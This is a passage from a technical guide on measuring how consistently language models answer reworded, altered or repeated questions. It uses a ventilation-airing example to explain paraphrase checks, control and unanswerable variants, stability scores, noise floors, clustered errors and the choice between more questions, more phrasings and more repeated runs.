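Many of these faults would leave the answer unchanged, but a single fault that changes it can distort a score that calls a question unstable after one different result. When Faghih and colleagues also required a second, newer model to approve each paraphrase, agreement rose to about 97.7%. The average number of paraphrases fell to 7.30 or 4.37, depending on the second model, and the same calculation then gives 16% or 10%. The overall pattern of results stayed the same under this stricter check, so faulty paraphrases probably didn't cause it.

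Technical questions need an expert as well, because a small change of wording can alter a quantity while the sentence sounds the same. If an alarm must sound at readings of "at least 25 ppm", a reading of 25 sets it off, but under "more than 25 ppm" it doesn't. Engineers measure gauge pressure from the pressure of the surrounding air and absolute pressure from a vacuum, so 2 bar gauge is about 3 bar absolute. A 10-litre cylinder that leaks until it matches the surrounding air releases about 20 litres of gas if it started at 2 bar gauge, but only about 10 if it started at 2 bar absolute. In the 60 cubic metre room, those amounts give 333 and 167 ppm, so a paraphrase that drops the word "gauge" or "absolute" can change the answer. Replacing "supplies" with "rated at" can also change it, because a fan that supplies 10 cubic metres a minute clears the room in 26.3 minutes, while one rated at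 10 may deliver only 9 and take 29.2.

Automatic checks can miss such errors. Romanou and colleagues tested the four kinds of change most likely to damage meaning: typing errors, deleted minor words, split words, and words run together. They had already kept typing errors out of equations. GPT-5, used as a judge, flagged only five of 2,400 altered questions as having lost crucial information, typically because an edit had changed a phrase such as "greater than", a scientific constant, or a small word like "of" between two quantities. Three experts also labelled a sample, and their labels matched the judge's 94% of the time. If that figure refers to the same yes-or-no question, the experts must have flagged several per cent of the sample, since the judge flagged almost none. The experts agreed with one another only 89% of the time, so some of their objections may have been doubtful too. Even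 so, the judge's preservation rate of 99.8% is probably too favourable.

Solving a question exposes more faults in its wording than reading it does. In *The "Question Neighbourhood" Approach for Systematic Evaluation of Code-Generating LLMs*, Honarvar, Rei and Donaldson asked two experienced programmers to solve an example of each of their 60 questions and compared the solutions with the answer key. As a result, they reworded ten questions and corrected ten faulty keys. A hygienist who solves a variant without seeing the seed may catch a missing "gauge" that someone comparing the two sentences would overlook. If there are too many variants to solve them all, a program can compare the numbers, units and phrases such as "at least" in each variant with those in its seed. The hygienist can then solve the variants where these differ and a random sample of the rest.

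### When a model writes the paraphrases

Models write most of the paraphrases in these studies because people are slow and expensive, but these paraphrases may be too easy. GPT-4o did the rewording in *Brittlebench*. Even the most harmful kind of paraphrase lowered the scores of six open models by no more than about 1.2 percentage points each on average, while the most harmful word-level change, such as typing errors, lowered them by 7 to 9.5. The pattern did not hold for GPT-5, which lost 5.7 points to paraphrase. Romanou and colleagues offer two explanations but tested neither. Models may cope well with paraphrase, or a model's rewording may make the question easier by replacing unusual phrasing with the standard language that models handle best. In the second case, the technician's "when are we under 25" would become "How long will it take for the concentration to fall below 25 ppm?",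 and the test would no longer include the phrasing it was meant to examine.

Automatic checking can add to this bias. If the judge misinterprets an odd but correct wording, it rejects that wording, so only those that at least one model interpreted correctly remain. Faghih and colleagues describe the instability they measured as a conservative lower bound on what users would encounter, partly because they controlled their paraphrases so carefully. That is plausible given the variety of language users might use, but faulty paraphrases increase the measured instability, so it isn't guaranteed to be a lower bound.

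Other evidence suggests that a model's rewording doesn't make questions easier. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini write five paraphrases for each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions. Most of the 34 models they tested did worse on the paraphrases than on the originals. On MMLU, a large set of exam questions, 28 models did worse, five did about the same and one improved. But the models may have seen the original questions in training, because they came from published benchmarks. A paraphrase that is harder than a memorised question could still be easier than a message from a hurried technician.

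A tester needs wordings from real users to find out whether a model's paraphrases are too easy. The tester could show 20 technicians a sketch of the room with its figures, so that they have no sentence to copy, and ask each to type the question. If their versions produce more answer flips than the model's paraphrases do, the paraphrases are too easy. Lunardi and colleagues plan to add user-written paraphrases to their work. Until a tester has user-written paraphrases, it is sensible to use one model to write the paraphrases and a different one to check them, and to test neither. Faghih and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini for both jobs and also tested it.

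### Control variants

A model that replied "26.3 minutes" to everything would pass every test described so far. Something close to this happened in the results of Lunardi and colleagues, where six of the 34 models had almost identical scores on every benchmark, averaging 24%. A model that always chose the same one of four options would score about that much, and rewording a question would never change its answer.

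Control variants catch this problem. If the fan's airflow is halved to 5 cubic metres a minute, the time should double to 12 × ln 80, or about 52.6 minutes. Other controls show whether the model is using the right formula. Doubling the starting concentration to 4,000 ppm adds only 6 × ln 2, or 4.2 minutes, for a total of 30.5 minutes, so a model that answers 52.6 has treated the time as proportional to the concentration. Doubling both the room's volume and the airflow leaves the answer at 26.3 minutes.

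Software testers call a rule of this kind a *metamorphic relation*. Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues (2025), in *Test It Before You Trust It*, write it as

P(f(x)) = g(P(x)),

where x is the question, P(x) is the model's answer, f is the change to the question and g is the change that should follow in the answer. For a meaning-preserving variant, g leaves the answer alone. For the halved airflow, it doubles the time. Like an invariance test, this check needs no answer key, but it can't replace one. A model that uses a base-10 logarithm will answer 11.4 minutes for the original and 22.8 for the halved airflow, which satisfies the relation exactly and is wrong both times.

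### Questions that have no answer

Some controls have no numerical answer. Suppose the fan only recirculates the room's air, with no filter and no outside air. The concentration then stays at 2,000 ppm however long the fan runs, so the correct answer is that waiting won't help. A technician who was told "26.3 minutes" and entered the room after that time would be exposed to 80 times the target concentration.

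Golsefid altered the school arithmetic problems in five ways that made them unanswerable. GPT-4o-mini graded the replies, giving 1 to a reply that named the fault and 0 to a confident answer. The table shows each type of change applied to the ventilation question, with the range of average scores across the four models.

| Fault | Ventilation example | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | The question doesn't give the airflow | 0.92–0.95 |
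| Invented evidence | The question relies on a study that doesn't exist | 0.78–0.90 |
| A value nobody can know yet | The question asks for the meter reading after next year's spill | 0.36–0.74 |
| An invented entity | The question gives the airflow in a made-up unit | 0.33–0.67 |
| An impossible premise | The question asks when a recirculating fan will clear the room | 0.07–0.08 for three models, 0.47 for the fourth |

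Every model did poorly on the impossible premises, typically carrying the arithmetic through and returning a number. Phi-4-mini, a small open model from Microsoft, did best but still missed more than half. It was the least accurate of the four on the unaltered problems. o4-mini was the most accurate on those, but did no better than GPT-4o-mini on the impossible premises.

The study has some weaknesses. The prompt asked for a final number in a fixed format, which may have encouraged the models to supply one. That can't be the whole explanation, because they usually pointed out missing information under the same prompt. No person checked the grader's verdicts, and the five categories had only 389 questions in total. The models are also older than the current generation, so newer ones may do better. Even so, the contrast between the first and last rows suggests that a model can ask for a missing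 fact and still fail to recognise other kinds of bad question, so a test that only removes facts can't show whether a model recognises bad questions in general.

Each unanswerable question should be paired with a similar answerable one, so that a model can't do well by objecting to everything. The recirculating fan question becomes answerable if the fan passes 10 cubic metres of room air a minute through a filter that removes all the vapour. The original equation then applies, and the answer is again 26.3 minutes.

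Scores for unanswerable questions also belong in a separate column. In Golsefid's overall results, o4-mini's accuracy fell from 98% on the unaltered problems to 65% at the fifth level of severity. Much of that fall came from the impossible premises included at that level rather than from heavy rewording.

### Question neighbourhoods

A tester can write a few controls by hand, but a template can produce hundreds. Honarvar, Rei and Donaldson, at Imperial College London, did this for programming problems. They call the set of questions from one template a *question neighbourhood*. One of their templates asks for a function that adds up the even numbers in a list from position p₁ to position p₂, both inclusive. A rule limits the values to sensible ones (p₂ can't come before p₁), and a matching template generates the tests for each answer. In general, if a template T has parameters p₁ to pₙ, each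 with a set of allowed values Vᵢ, and a rule C that the values must satisfy together, the neighbourhood is

N(T) = { T(v₁, …, vₙ) : each vᵢ is in Vᵢ and C(v₁, …, vₙ) holds }.

The ventilation question fits this form. Its parameters are the room's volume, the airflow, and the starting and target concentrations. All four must be positive, and the target must be below the starting concentration. The answer key is the formula for the airing time. A tester could quickly generate 100 rooms, and those exact rooms are unlikely to be in any model's training data.

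The researchers wrote 60 templates and generated a "neighbourhood" of 100 questions from each. They put every question to 22 models five times at each of two temperature settings, for 1.32 million replies in total. At temperature zero, the best four models (two versions each of Claude 3.5 and GPT-4) answered 98% or 99% of the questions in a typical neighbourhood correctly in all five runs. But for each of these models, 12 to 14 of the 60 neighbourhoods were outliers with much lower scores. The models are from 2023 and 2024, so the exact figures are out of date.

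The most useful result for a tester is a neighbourhood that a model only partly solves, because the failures may share a cause. Suppose a model got most of the 100 rooms right but failed whenever the starting concentration was exactly 10 or 100 times the target. The tester might suspect that round powers of ten lead it to use a base-10 logarithm. Honarvar and colleagues argue that all the questions in a neighbourhood should be about equally hard, so a partial failure points to a gap in the model's reasoning. Calculation questions are only roughly equal in difficulty, though. Dividing 60 by 10 is easier than dividing 57.3 by 8.9, and a model may get the division wrong even if its reasoning about ventilation is sound. The tester can tell arithmetic errors from reasoning errors by checking whether the model set up the right formula before it calculated.

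### Choosing the mix of variants

The tester can also use the logs to decide how many variants of each kind to include. Two people independently label a random sample of messages for features such as typing errors, unusual units, pasted text and language, then settle their disagreements. The share of messages with each feature gives an estimate of the operational profile, the distribution of what users send.

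Copying these shares directly would leave too few examples of rare kinds. If 2% of messages are in another language, a set of 200 variants would contain four of them. It's better to write, say, 50 of each kind and apply the shares as weights afterwards. Suppose that 70% of messages are plain, 20% include pasted text, 8% use unusual units and 2% are in another language, and that the answer flips on 1%, 5%, 10% and 30% of them respectively. A simple average of the four rates is 11.5%, but the weighted rate is

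0.70 × 1% + 0.20 × 5% + 0.08 × 10% + 0.02 × 30% = 3.1%.

The second figure describes the average user much better, but it doesn't show the 30% rate that users of another language would face. The tester should therefore also report the separate rates.

Logs can underrepresent people who got bad answers, since they may have stopped asking. A new system has no logs, so a short trial with a few dozen users is a reasonable start. Sometimes the "user" is another program that fills in a template. Honarvar and colleagues point out that such programs can produce odd values that no person would type, so the tester should sample from the program's real output and include its extremes.

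### Errors that invalidate a test set

The most damaging error is to give a variant the wrong expected answer, because the test then penalises a model for being right. *Test It Before You Trust It* contains two examples. In a test of whether a message is positive or negative, Racharak and colleagues imitated a typing error by changing "I'm so tired" to "I'm so tried", but "tried" is a different English word. To test negation, they changed "would it be common to find a penguin in Miami?" to "would it be not uncommon". Under their formula, the answer should reverse, but "not uncommon" means roughly "common", so a model that correctly gave the same answer would fail.

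Changing two things at once also makes it unclear which one affected the answer. Lunardi and colleagues kept the answer options in their original order when they reworded the questions, because otherwise a bias towards the first option could have looked like an effect of the wording.

Uneven filtering is harder to notice. Golsefid's checks rejected 1,200 of 5,673 candidate variants and left 818 formatting changes but only 573 paraphrases. If a long, complex question loses most of its paraphrases, an average over all variants will give more weight to the simple questions. Averaging within each seed question first, then across seed questions, avoids this.

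The tester should also set the rules for removing a variant before any model answers it. Otherwise, the tester may reread the variants that a model got wrong and delete the ambiguous ones, but keep equally ambiguous ones that it got right. If a fault turns up after the model has answered, someone who hasn't seen the replies should review every variant of that kind. Developers who use the variants to improve a prompt need a new set, made from seeds they haven't seen, to find out whether the improvement is real.

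## Scoring stability and planning the number of runs

After grading, the tester has a row of results for each question, with one result per wording. The invented results below are for five questions like the ventilation one, each about a different room. The model answered each wording once.

| | Original | Rewording 1 | Rewording 2 | Rewording 3 | Rewording 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room A | right | right | right | right | right |
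| Room B | right | wrong | wrong | right | wrong |
| Room C | wrong | right | right | right | right |
| Room D | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Room E | right | right | right | wrong | right |

The model got three of the five original questions right (60%) and 12 of the 20 rewordings right (60%). The results changed with the wording in three of the five rooms, but a tester who compared only the averages would conclude that rewording had no effect. The averages match because the gains in Room C exactly offset the losses in Rooms B and E.

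### Scores for one question

The simplest score is the *share of the most common answer*. If n versions of a question produce answer y a total of n(y) times, the score is

max n(y) / n.

Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, use it to compare factual questions with questions about opinions. Suppose Room B is the 60 cubic metre room and its five answers were 26.3, 11.4, 11.4, 26.3 and 11.4 minutes. The most common answer, 11.4 minutes, is wrong but has a share of 60%.

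*Pairwise agreement* is the chance that two versions, picked at random, have the same answer:

Σ n(y)(n(y) − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

For Room B this is (3 × 2 + 2 × 1) / (5 × 4), or 40%. If one of the wrong answers had been 18.0 minutes, agreement between the numbers would be 20%, but agreement between the grades (right or wrong) would still be 40%. A tester therefore has to state whether the score compares numbers or grades.

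Pairwise agreement is the better choice when some questions have more versions than others, as they usually do after filtering out faulty paraphrases. A model that guesses at random among four options has an average top share of 62.5% with two versions and close to 25% with hundreds, but its pairwise agreement averages 25% in both cases.

For tasks with a fixed list of C categories, Errica and colleagues calculate their 0-to-1 measure of variation as the normalised entropy, −Σ p(c) ln p(c) / ln C, where p(c) is the average probability of category c across the wordings. This score doesn't suit questions without a fixed list of possible answers, such as the ventilation question.

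### Scores for a set of questions

Unlike the scores above, most of the scores in the next table need an answer key, because they are calculated from whether each answer is right or wrong. In the table, s is the share of a question's versions that the model got right, and the majority result is the more common result, right or wrong, across all versions of the question.

| Score | How to calculate it | Value for the five rooms | What it measures |
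|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch rate | Share of questions whose original result differs from the majority result | 40% (B and C) | How often a test with one wording would misjudge a question |
| Conflicting answers | Share of questions with 0 < s < 1 | 60% (B, C and E) | How many questions had results that varied at all |
| Accuracy on any version | Share of questions with s > 0 | 80% | What the model can get right if the wording happens to suit it |
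| Accuracy on all versions | Share of questions with s = 1 | 20% | What the model gets right in every wording tested |
| Flip rate, right to wrong | Of the questions right in the original, the share with a wrong majority | 1 in 3 (B) | How far to trust a correct result from one wording |
| Flip rate, wrong to right | Of the questions wrong in the original, the share with a right majority | 1 in 2 (C) | How many failures came from an unlucky wording |

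Faghih and colleagues use all six scores and call the gap between accuracy on any version and accuracy on all versions the "reliability gap". For the five rooms, it is 60 percentage points. The gap depends on the number of versions, because adding a version can widen it but never narrow it. So two models can be compared on these scores only if they answered the same versions.

*reliable@k* is accuracy on all versions when each question has exactly k of them. For one question,

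reliable@k = 1 if the model passes all k versions, and 0 otherwise,

and the score for a test set is the average over its questions. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, introduced the score and report that performance can fall by up to 61.8%. That figure is a relative drop, for the weakest of their 46 models. Qwen3-0.6B followed 58.0% of the original instructions but passed all ten versions for only 22.2% of them. GPT-5 fell from 95.9% to 78.4%, a relative drop of 18.3%.

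Rewording alone doesn't account for these drops. Dong and colleagues wrote nine "cousin prompts" for each of 541 instructions. Three reworded the instruction, three added an unrelated requirement, and three changed the requirement or the task, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words". The last three change the meaning and may be harder. Passing ten tests is also harder than passing one, even for a model that isn't especially sensitive to wording. If GPT-5 had passed each version independently 95.9% of the time, it would have passed all ten only 66% of the time. Its actual score is higher because its failures were concentrated in a minority of the instructions.

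The pass^k score looks similar to reliable@k, but it requires all k runs of a single prompt to succeed. It measures sampling stability, while reliable@k measures stability across related prompts.

### The size of the change

A count of flips treats every change alike. With repeated runs, a tester can measure how far the success rate moved. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, did this after placing meaningless text in front of exam questions. For question i, let Δᵢ be the average success rate with the change minus the success rate without it. With N questions,

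Instability = (1/N) Σ |Δᵢ|.

*Instability* is the mean absolute change per question, so gains and losses both add to it. *Worst-tail Degradation* is the mean loss among the K% of questions that lost most. If m is the number of questions in that group,

Worst-tail Degradation = −(1/m) Σ Δᵢ, summed over the m lowest values of Δᵢ.

In the five rooms, the changes are 0, −75, +100, 0 and −25 percentage points. They average zero, but Instability is 40 points. With K set at 20%, the tail contains only Room B, so Worst-tail Degradation is 75 points. High Instability can come mostly from improvements, so a tester who cares about harm should report Worst-tail Degradation as well.

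Both scores need to be read alongside the baseline accuracy. If a model gets only 4% of the questions right, its accuracy can't fall much further, so a low Worst-tail Degradation would not count in its favor.

### Separating phrasing from chance

The tester ran each wording only once for each of the five rooms, so the differences in the answers might have nothing to do with wording. The model might have given both right and wrong answers to Room B if the tester had asked the original question five times. Only repeated runs of each wording can separate the effect of wording from variation between runs.

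Suppose a tester asks a model the ventilation question in five phrasings, 20 times each. The table below shows invented results, where p is the share of runs that were correct.

| Phrasing | Correct runs | p | Variance within the phrasing, p(1 − p) | Squared distance from the mean, (p − 0.80)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.0400 |
| Facts reordered | 19 | 0.95 | 0.0475 | 0.0225 |
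| Litres | 18 | 0.90 | 0.0900 | 0.0100 |
| Hurried message | 18 | 0.90 | 0.0900 | 0.0100 |
| Email pasted above | 5 | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0.3025 |
| Average | 16 | 0.80 | 0.083 | 0.077 |

For results that are either right or wrong, the total variance depends only on the mean. Here it is 0.80 × 0.20, or 0.160. The *law of total variance* splits it into two parts:

total variance = average variance within phrasings + variance between phrasings
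0.160 = 0.083 + 0.077.

Phrasing therefore accounts for about 48% of the variance (0.077 / 0.160). If the model had answered each of the five phrasings correctly in 80% of runs, the mean would have been the same, but the variance between phrasings would have been zero.

The 48% is slightly too high because, with only 20 runs, each phrasing's observed success rate differs from its true rate, which adds to the spread between phrasings. The variance of a rate measured over 20 runs is p(1 − p) / 20, which averages 0.083 / 20, or about 0.004. Subtracting this from the variance between phrasings leaves 0.073, or about 46% of the total.

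Nearly four-fifths of the variance between phrasings comes from the pasted email. The variance between the other four is only 0.0017, no more than chance would typically produce. This suggests that the pasted email causes a problem, while the test found no difference among the other phrasings. Reporting only that "phrasing explains 46% of the variance" would suggest a more general sensitivity to phrasing. The percentage also depends on which phrasings the tester wrote, since another set of five might include two bad ones or none.

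Pairwise agreement is a more intuitive way to see the same data. Two runs of the same phrasing agree about 83% of the time, and two runs of different phrasings agree about 64%. The 19-point difference is the effect of phrasing. A tester who reported only the 64% would attribute all the disagreement to phrasing, when some of it comes from chance.

With one run per phrasing, the split is impossible because each p would be 0 or 1, the variance within phrasings would be zero, and all the variation would look like an effect of phrasing. *Brittlebench* (Romanou et al.) used one run per prompt, so it describes the share of variance it attributes to prompts as an upper bound.

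### Why temperature zero doesn't solve the problem

Faghih et al., Kamal et al. and Dong et al. all used greedy decoding. This is a reasonable way to test a system that runs at temperature zero, but it can misrepresent one that runs at a higher temperature.

Greedy decoding tends to turn a likely answer into a certain one. In the example, the first four phrasings would probably be right every time and the pasted email wrong every time. The mean would still be 80%, but phrasing would now account for all of the variance. Greedy decoding might also hide a drop in the success rate from 100% to 55%, yet turn a drop from 51% to 49% into a permanent change from right to wrong. This is only a rough guide, because choosing the most likely token at each step doesn't always produce the most likely final answer.

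In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise. In one of his hypothetical true-or-false tests, lowering it raises the model's average score from 67% to 75% and makes scores vary about five times as much between questions. He recommends averaging the scores of repeated answers instead, which leaves the expected score unchanged.

### Estimating the noise floor

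Instability and Worst-tail Degradation are positive even when a change has no effect. Suppose a model answers every question correctly 80% of the time, whatever the wording, and a tester runs each question 20 times in its original wording and 20 times in one rewording. By chance, the two observed success rates will differ by about 10 percentage points on average, which is the noise floor for Instability. The noise floor for Worst-tail Degradation is about 22 points, the apparent loss on the worst tenth of the questions.

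Questions differ in how variable their answers are, so a tester usually estimates the noise floor from the data with a *bootstrap*, a method that draws repeatedly from existing results. Zhang and colleagues used only the runs without the added text. For a test with 20 runs of the original wording and 20 of a rewording, the procedure would go as follows:

1. For each question, draw 20 grades at random from the 20 runs of the original wording, putting each grade back after drawing it. Treat these as the original.
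2. Draw another 20 from the same runs in the same way, and treat them as the rewording.
3. Calculate Instability and Worst-tail Degradation across all questions.
4. Repeat the whole process, for example 1,000 times, and average the scores.

Both sets of grades come from the same wording, so any difference between them is due to chance. The tester subtracts the average difference, called the floor, from the observed score. For GPT-5.5 on a set of hard exam questions, Zhang and colleagues measured a Worst-tail Degradation of 20.6 points with a floor of 10.6, so slightly more than half of the apparent loss was noise.

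The bootstrap understates the variance from sampling when there are few runs, on average by 5% with 20 runs and by a third with three. For example, if all three runs of the original wording were correct, every draw will be correct too, and the estimated noise for that question will be zero. A more direct check is to run the original wording again and score the new runs as if they were a rewording. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test of this kind, on two samples from the same model.

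### Why the worst cases look worse than they are

The 22-point loss in the noise-floor example arose because the tester used the same runs to pick the worst questions and to measure their loss. A question can land in the worst tenth because the rewording lowered its score or because its runs scored low by chance. Chance losses don't carry over to new runs, so these questions would show no loss on average in a second test.

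The same thing happens when a tester picks the worst phrasing. If five phrasings all have a true success rate of 80% and the tester runs each 20 times, the lowest observed rate will be about 70% on average. The pasted email's 25% is far below that, so chance is unlikely to explain it, but the tester should still measure that phrasing's success rate on new runs before quoting it.

When new runs are too expensive, the tester can split the existing ones. The tester uses half of the runs to choose the worst questions and the other half to measure the loss, then swaps the halves and averages the results over many random splits (Zhang and colleagues used 200). For GPT-5.5 on the same exam questions, this method gave a loss of 12.0 points, compared with 20.6 before any correction and 10.0 after subtracting the noise floor.

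The split-sample figure was higher than the bootstrap-corrected one in 31 of the study's 32 combinations of model and question set, probably because the bootstrap assumes that every question in the worst tail is there by luck. Some are there because the added text hurt performance on them, so subtracting the full floor removes too much. Zhang and colleagues caution that their correction isn't an unbiased estimate of the effect. A tester who wants to know how bad the worst cases are should prefer split samples or new runs.

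### Clustering

Suppose that a tester writes 60 questions with five phrasings each and runs every phrasing once. The 300 results aren't 300 independent pieces of evidence, because a model that fails one phrasing of a question is more likely to fail the others. Statisticians call each question a *cluster*. The correlation between two results in the same cluster is ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always match. With m results per cluster, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent results by a factor called the *design effect*:

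design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With five phrasings and ρ = 0.5, this is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so the 300 results give about as much information as 100 independent ones. If ρ were 1, they would give only as much as 60, one for each question.

If the model is right about 72% of the time, treating the 300 results as independent gives a 95% interval of about ±5 points around the average, but the correct interval is about ±9 points. Miller found a similar effect in MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Allowing for the clusters raised the standard error (the typical error of an average) from 0.86 to 1.62 points, so the 2,500 answers were worth about 700 independent ones.

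When every question has the same number of results, the tester can avoid the problem by averaging each question's results and calculating the standard error from the 60 averages. For scores such as Worst-tail Degradation, which have no simple formula for their error, a bootstrap that draws whole questions, together with all their phrasings and runs, is easier. Zhang and colleagues do this, and so does *A Calibrated Instrument*. The Python library *evalci* (2026) calculates clustered standard errors automatically.

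Clustering makes an average less precise but comparisons between wordings more precise. A hard question is hard in both wordings, so its difficulty largely cancels when the tester subtracts one result from the other. With 60 questions and ρ = 0.5, the standard error of the difference between two wordings is about 5.8 points, compared with 8.2 points if each wording had a different set of 60 questions.

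### More questions, more phrasings or more repeats

A budget of 300 replies could cover 300 questions once each or 12 questions in five phrasings with five runs of each. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives a formula for such choices. For one model and one grader, with N questions, P phrasings written separately for each question and R runs of each phrasing, it simplifies to

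variance of the average = σ²(questions)/N + σ²(phrasings)/(NP) + σ²(runs)/(NPR).

A small pilot test can estimate the three variances. Suppose they are 0.10 between questions, 0.05 between phrasings of a question and 0.05 between runs of a phrasing. These values correspond to ρ = 0.5 in the clustering example. Each design in the table uses 300 replies.

| Questions | Phrasings of each | Runs of each phrasing | Standard error of average accuracy | What the design can show about stability |
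|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 1 | 2.6 points | Nothing |
| 60 | 5 | 1 | 4.5 points | Phrasing and chance combined |
| 60 | 1 | 5 | 5.2 points | Chance only |
| 30 | 5 | 2 | 6.2 points | Phrasing and chance separately |
| 12 | 5 | 5 | 9.7 points | Phrasing and chance separately, for very few questions |

Messing's results concern average scores, and the design that measures average accuracy best can't measure stability at all. Messing found that repeats were a poor use of the budget on the MMLU exam questions, because differences between questions produced about 80% of the variance of the average. His formula recommended using all the available questions first and then adding prompts. Spending the budget instead on three runs of each question with one prompt gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error.

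*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) finds repeats more useful because it studies comparisons between models. On 164 programming problems, a difference between two typical models must be about 11 points to be statistically significant if the tester ignores that both answered the same problems. Comparing them problem by problem lowers this threshold to about 8 points, and averaging repeated answers as well lowers it to between 2 and 4. The problem-by-problem comparison cancels out differences in difficulty, and much of what remains is sampling noise, which repeats reduce. A stability test also compares results on the same questions, so repeats are probably more useful there than Messing's figures suggest.

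Repeating questions still brings diminishing returns. In Miller's simple example, where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, asking each question twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third. Asking four times cuts it by half, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds.

The number of phrasings matters most for finding rare failures. If one phrasing in five causes trouble, as in the worked example, five random phrasings have a 67% chance of including at least one that does. If only one in 20 causes trouble, the chance is 23%, and even 30 phrasings raise it only to 79%. Errica and colleagues chose 30 rephrasings because using more barely changed their average scores, but they say the right number depends on the available computing power and how steady the scores need to be.

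The number of runs needed depends on how large a difference the tester needs to detect. A tester needs about eight runs of each phrasing to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 90% success rate from a 25% rate. Distinguishing 90% from 80% with the same probability takes about 200 runs of each. The 20 runs in the worked example were therefore enough to show that the pasted email did worse, but far too few to rank the other four phrasings.

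For most purposes, it makes sense to test in two stages. A tester who can collect 1,200 replies could use 600 of them to run 60 questions in five phrasings, twice each. Two runs per phrasing give little information about any one question, but across all 60 they are enough to estimate how much of the disagreement comes from chance. The tester can then pick the 30 phrasings that did worst and use the other 600 replies to run each one 20 more times. Because these new runs weren't used to choose the phrasings, they give an unbiased measure of how bad those phrasings are.

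### What to report

Readers can interpret a stability score only if they know how the tester produced it. A report should state the following:

- **Model version.** The exact version and the dates of the test, since a company can change the model behind a name. Kamal and colleagues identify their models only by family, such as Llama or Qwen, and acknowledge that future work should give exact versions and sizes.
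- **Settings.** The temperature, the amount of reasoning the model may do, any system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the question), and any tools.
- **Variants.** The full text of every version, who or what wrote it, how the tester checked its meaning, and which versions the tester removed. Messing excluded a prompt that didn't ask for a letter as the answer, because many replies to it were cut off before they reached one. If he had kept it and marked those replies wrong, the share of variance due to prompts would have risen from 2.7% to 70%.
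- **Grader.** The rule for treating two answers as the same, the acceptable range, the version and instructions of any model used as a judge, the results of its audit, and separate counts of refusals and unreadable replies.
- **Counts.** The number of questions, phrasings per question and runs per phrasing. "1,200 replies" could describe any of dozens of designs.
- **Scores and intervals.** Accuracy as well as stability, the noise floor beside each uncorrected score, and 95% intervals that treat each question as a cluster. An interval based only on rerunning the same questions describes those questions, so Messing advises readers to treat it as a lower bound on the uncertainty.

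A summary of results for the ventilation questions might read: "Across 60 questions, each with an original wording (16 runs) and four rewordings (four runs each), average accuracy was 72% (95% interval 64% to 80%, resampling whole questions). Instability was 18 points, with a noise floor of 6." A reader can see that the answers varied more than chance would explain, and that a second model that averaged 75% on another set of 60 questions wouldn't be clearly better.

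## How stable models are on general and scientific questions

Most large stability tests use questions with an answer key, such as science exam questions, school arithmetic and trivia. The results depend heavily on what the tester changes and on whether the model is allowed to reason before answering.

### Asking the same question again

In *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT whether research supported each of 719 business hypotheses, sending each prompt ten times. The hypotheses came from papers published since 2021, according to Washington State University's *AI gets a D*. Accuracy was 76.5% with GPT-3.5 in 2024 and 80% with GPT-5 mini in 2025. For more than a quarter of the hypotheses, at least one of the ten answers was wrong.

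That last figure does not measure instability, because a hypothesis that the model got wrong all ten times also has "at least one" wrong answer. Suppose that 80% is the average over all ten runs and that exactly a quarter of the hypotheses had a wrong answer. The replies to that quarter were then right only 20% of the time, because 75% + 0.25 × 20% = 80%. The model may have got many of those hypotheses wrong every time, so the share that received both right and wrong answers could be anywhere from about 6% to 25% of all hypotheses.

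GPT-5 mini's bias toward answering "supported" may be a bigger problem than its variation. In 2025, its accuracy was only 16.4% on hypotheses that the research did not support, according to the abstract of *Unstable Intelligence*. Its overall accuracy was 80%, which is possible only if the research supported at least 76% of the hypotheses. A program that always answered "supported" would have been perfectly stable and scored at least 76%, so GPT-5 mini's score was at most four points higher. Cicek and colleagues adjust the 80% for chance and get 60%, but that adjustment compares the model with a coin toss, which would score lower than a program that always answers "supported".

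Models also give varying answers to repeated prompts in office work. Bogavelli, Bamgbose and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models for the software company ServiceNow in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models in Enterprise Applications*. The models summarised support cases and chats, answered questions from documents and extracted details from requests. Each model received some prompts twice, at temperature zero and with a fixed random seed where the model supported one. GPT-4.1 judged most of the replies. On average, 5.7% of the pairs of replies differed both in content and in at least one measure of quality, such as completeness. This rate is the baseline for judging the effects of the other changes in the study.

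### Rewording the question

Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models with paraphrased questions. The models range from GPT-3.5 to the GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3 families of 2025, so none is a current frontier model. The table gives the lowest and highest result among the models for each set of questions. A question counts as a mismatch if its original grade differs from the majority grade, and as having conflicting answers if any of its wordings receive different grades.

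| Question set | Change in average accuracy (points) | Mismatch | Conflicting answers | Conflicting answers, GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short facts) | −2.4 to +0.1 | 1.8–21.8% | 4.2–47.2% | 29.7% |
| TruthfulQA (popular misconceptions) | −3.9 to +2.9 | 9.1–23.1% | 21.0–47.4% | 21.0% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | −6.4 to −3.3 | 2.7–17.7% | 15.1–47.6% | 15.1% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | −7.3 to +3.2 | 4.1–23.3% | 6.3–31.8% | 7.7% |

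The most striking case is Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, on TruthfulQA. Its accuracy was 16.9% both with the original wording and by majority grade, but the two grades differed on 23.1% of the questions.

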